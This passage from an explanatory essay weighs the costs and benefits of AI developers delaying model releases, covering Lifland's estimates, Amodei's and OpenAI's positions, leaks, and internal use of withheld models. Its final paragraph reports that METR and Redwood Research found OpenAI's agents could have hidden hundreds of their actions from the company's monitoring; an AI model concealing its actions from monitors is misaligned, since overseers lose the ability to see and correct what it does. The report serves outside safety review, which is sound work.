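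The 14-day wait could matter more, even though it looks smaller, because it would apply to every new model. AI systems help to build their successors, so each wait also delays later models. Lifland estimates that if developers kept to it throughout the takeoff, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in law, the delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. The estimates for this longer wait generously assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model. All the estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

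Releasing a model six weeks late is therefore a large sacrifice for Anthropic, because it can fall that far behind its rivals. But the delay hardly slows the field as a whole, since those rivals carry on and Anthropic's own research continues too.

A delay can also help in ways that don't depend on dates. If 100 people work on safety instead of capabilities for those six weeks, that adds more than eleven person-years of safety work. Anthropic is also learning how to carry out a slowdown, which Lifland counts as a benefit of the 14-day wait. The delay may make it easier for others to follow, though it is too early to know whether any will.

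Lifland wants much more. He thinks developers should pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would have them resume only if China is determined to race, and then as slowly as they can without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks AI can be built safely. They also disagree about how much time alignment needs. For someone who expects alignment to take many years, a delay of six weeks, or even six months, is too short to matter.

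### The case against holding back

#### Gradual release

After GPT-2, OpenAI came to favour releasing models early and often, a policy it calls iterative deployment. Altman argues that society adapts better to small steps and that waiting builds up an overhang. OpenAI also holds that developers learn things from real users that they would never learn in a laboratory.

Good evidence supports the claim that developers learn from releasing their models. Before it offered GPT-3 to customers, OpenAI worried most about political disinformation. The misuse it then found included racist role-play and spam for dubious medical products. Microsoft likewise learned from the public how Sydney behaved in long conversations.

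The claim about small steps is weaker, because a gradual release prepares only the people who are paying attention. ChatGPT was a small step for developers who already used OpenAI's models, but a large one for everybody else.

The policy also takes the time between releases for granted. If each release brings in money and competitors, the next one comes sooner, and society has less time to adjust to it. Learning from mistakes also requires being able to recover from them. People could recover from a rude chatbot's mistakes, but it is less obvious that they could recover from those of a model that can break into well-defended computers. OpenAI's treatment of Astra suggests that the company shares this doubt.

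#### Leaks and rivals

Withholding a model for long is also hard. Students replicated GPT-2 within six months, LaMDA's developers left Google and took their knowledge with them, and a draft revealed the existence of Anthropic's Mythos model. Amodei has said that when Anthropic withheld Claude, a couple of other companies could already see how powerful such models were.

This argument gives good reason not to expect a single company to prevent a race, but little reason never to delay a release. Each of these delays gained some time, and how much depended mostly on how many others could release a similar system. In 2021 very few companies could have launched a chatbot like LaMDA, and because they were all cautious, the public couldn't use such systems for more than a year. Now that several developers are within a few months of each other, one company acting alone can gain a few months at most.

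#### Secrecy and internal use

The most serious objection to withholding a model is that the company may still use it for its own research. That would bring dangerous AI closer without the public concern that might restrain it.

OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside laboratories and how they drive research there. In that September post, the company reported that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. No one could have worked this out from OpenAI's products alone.

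A company can publish such facts without releasing the model, but outsiders then have to take its word for them. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said after the attack on his company that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. Hugging Face's business depends on openly shared models, so he has an interest in saying this. But outsiders do find problems that developers miss. In a trial review in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, discovered that OpenAI's agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not yet been able to confirm this when they published their findings in October.
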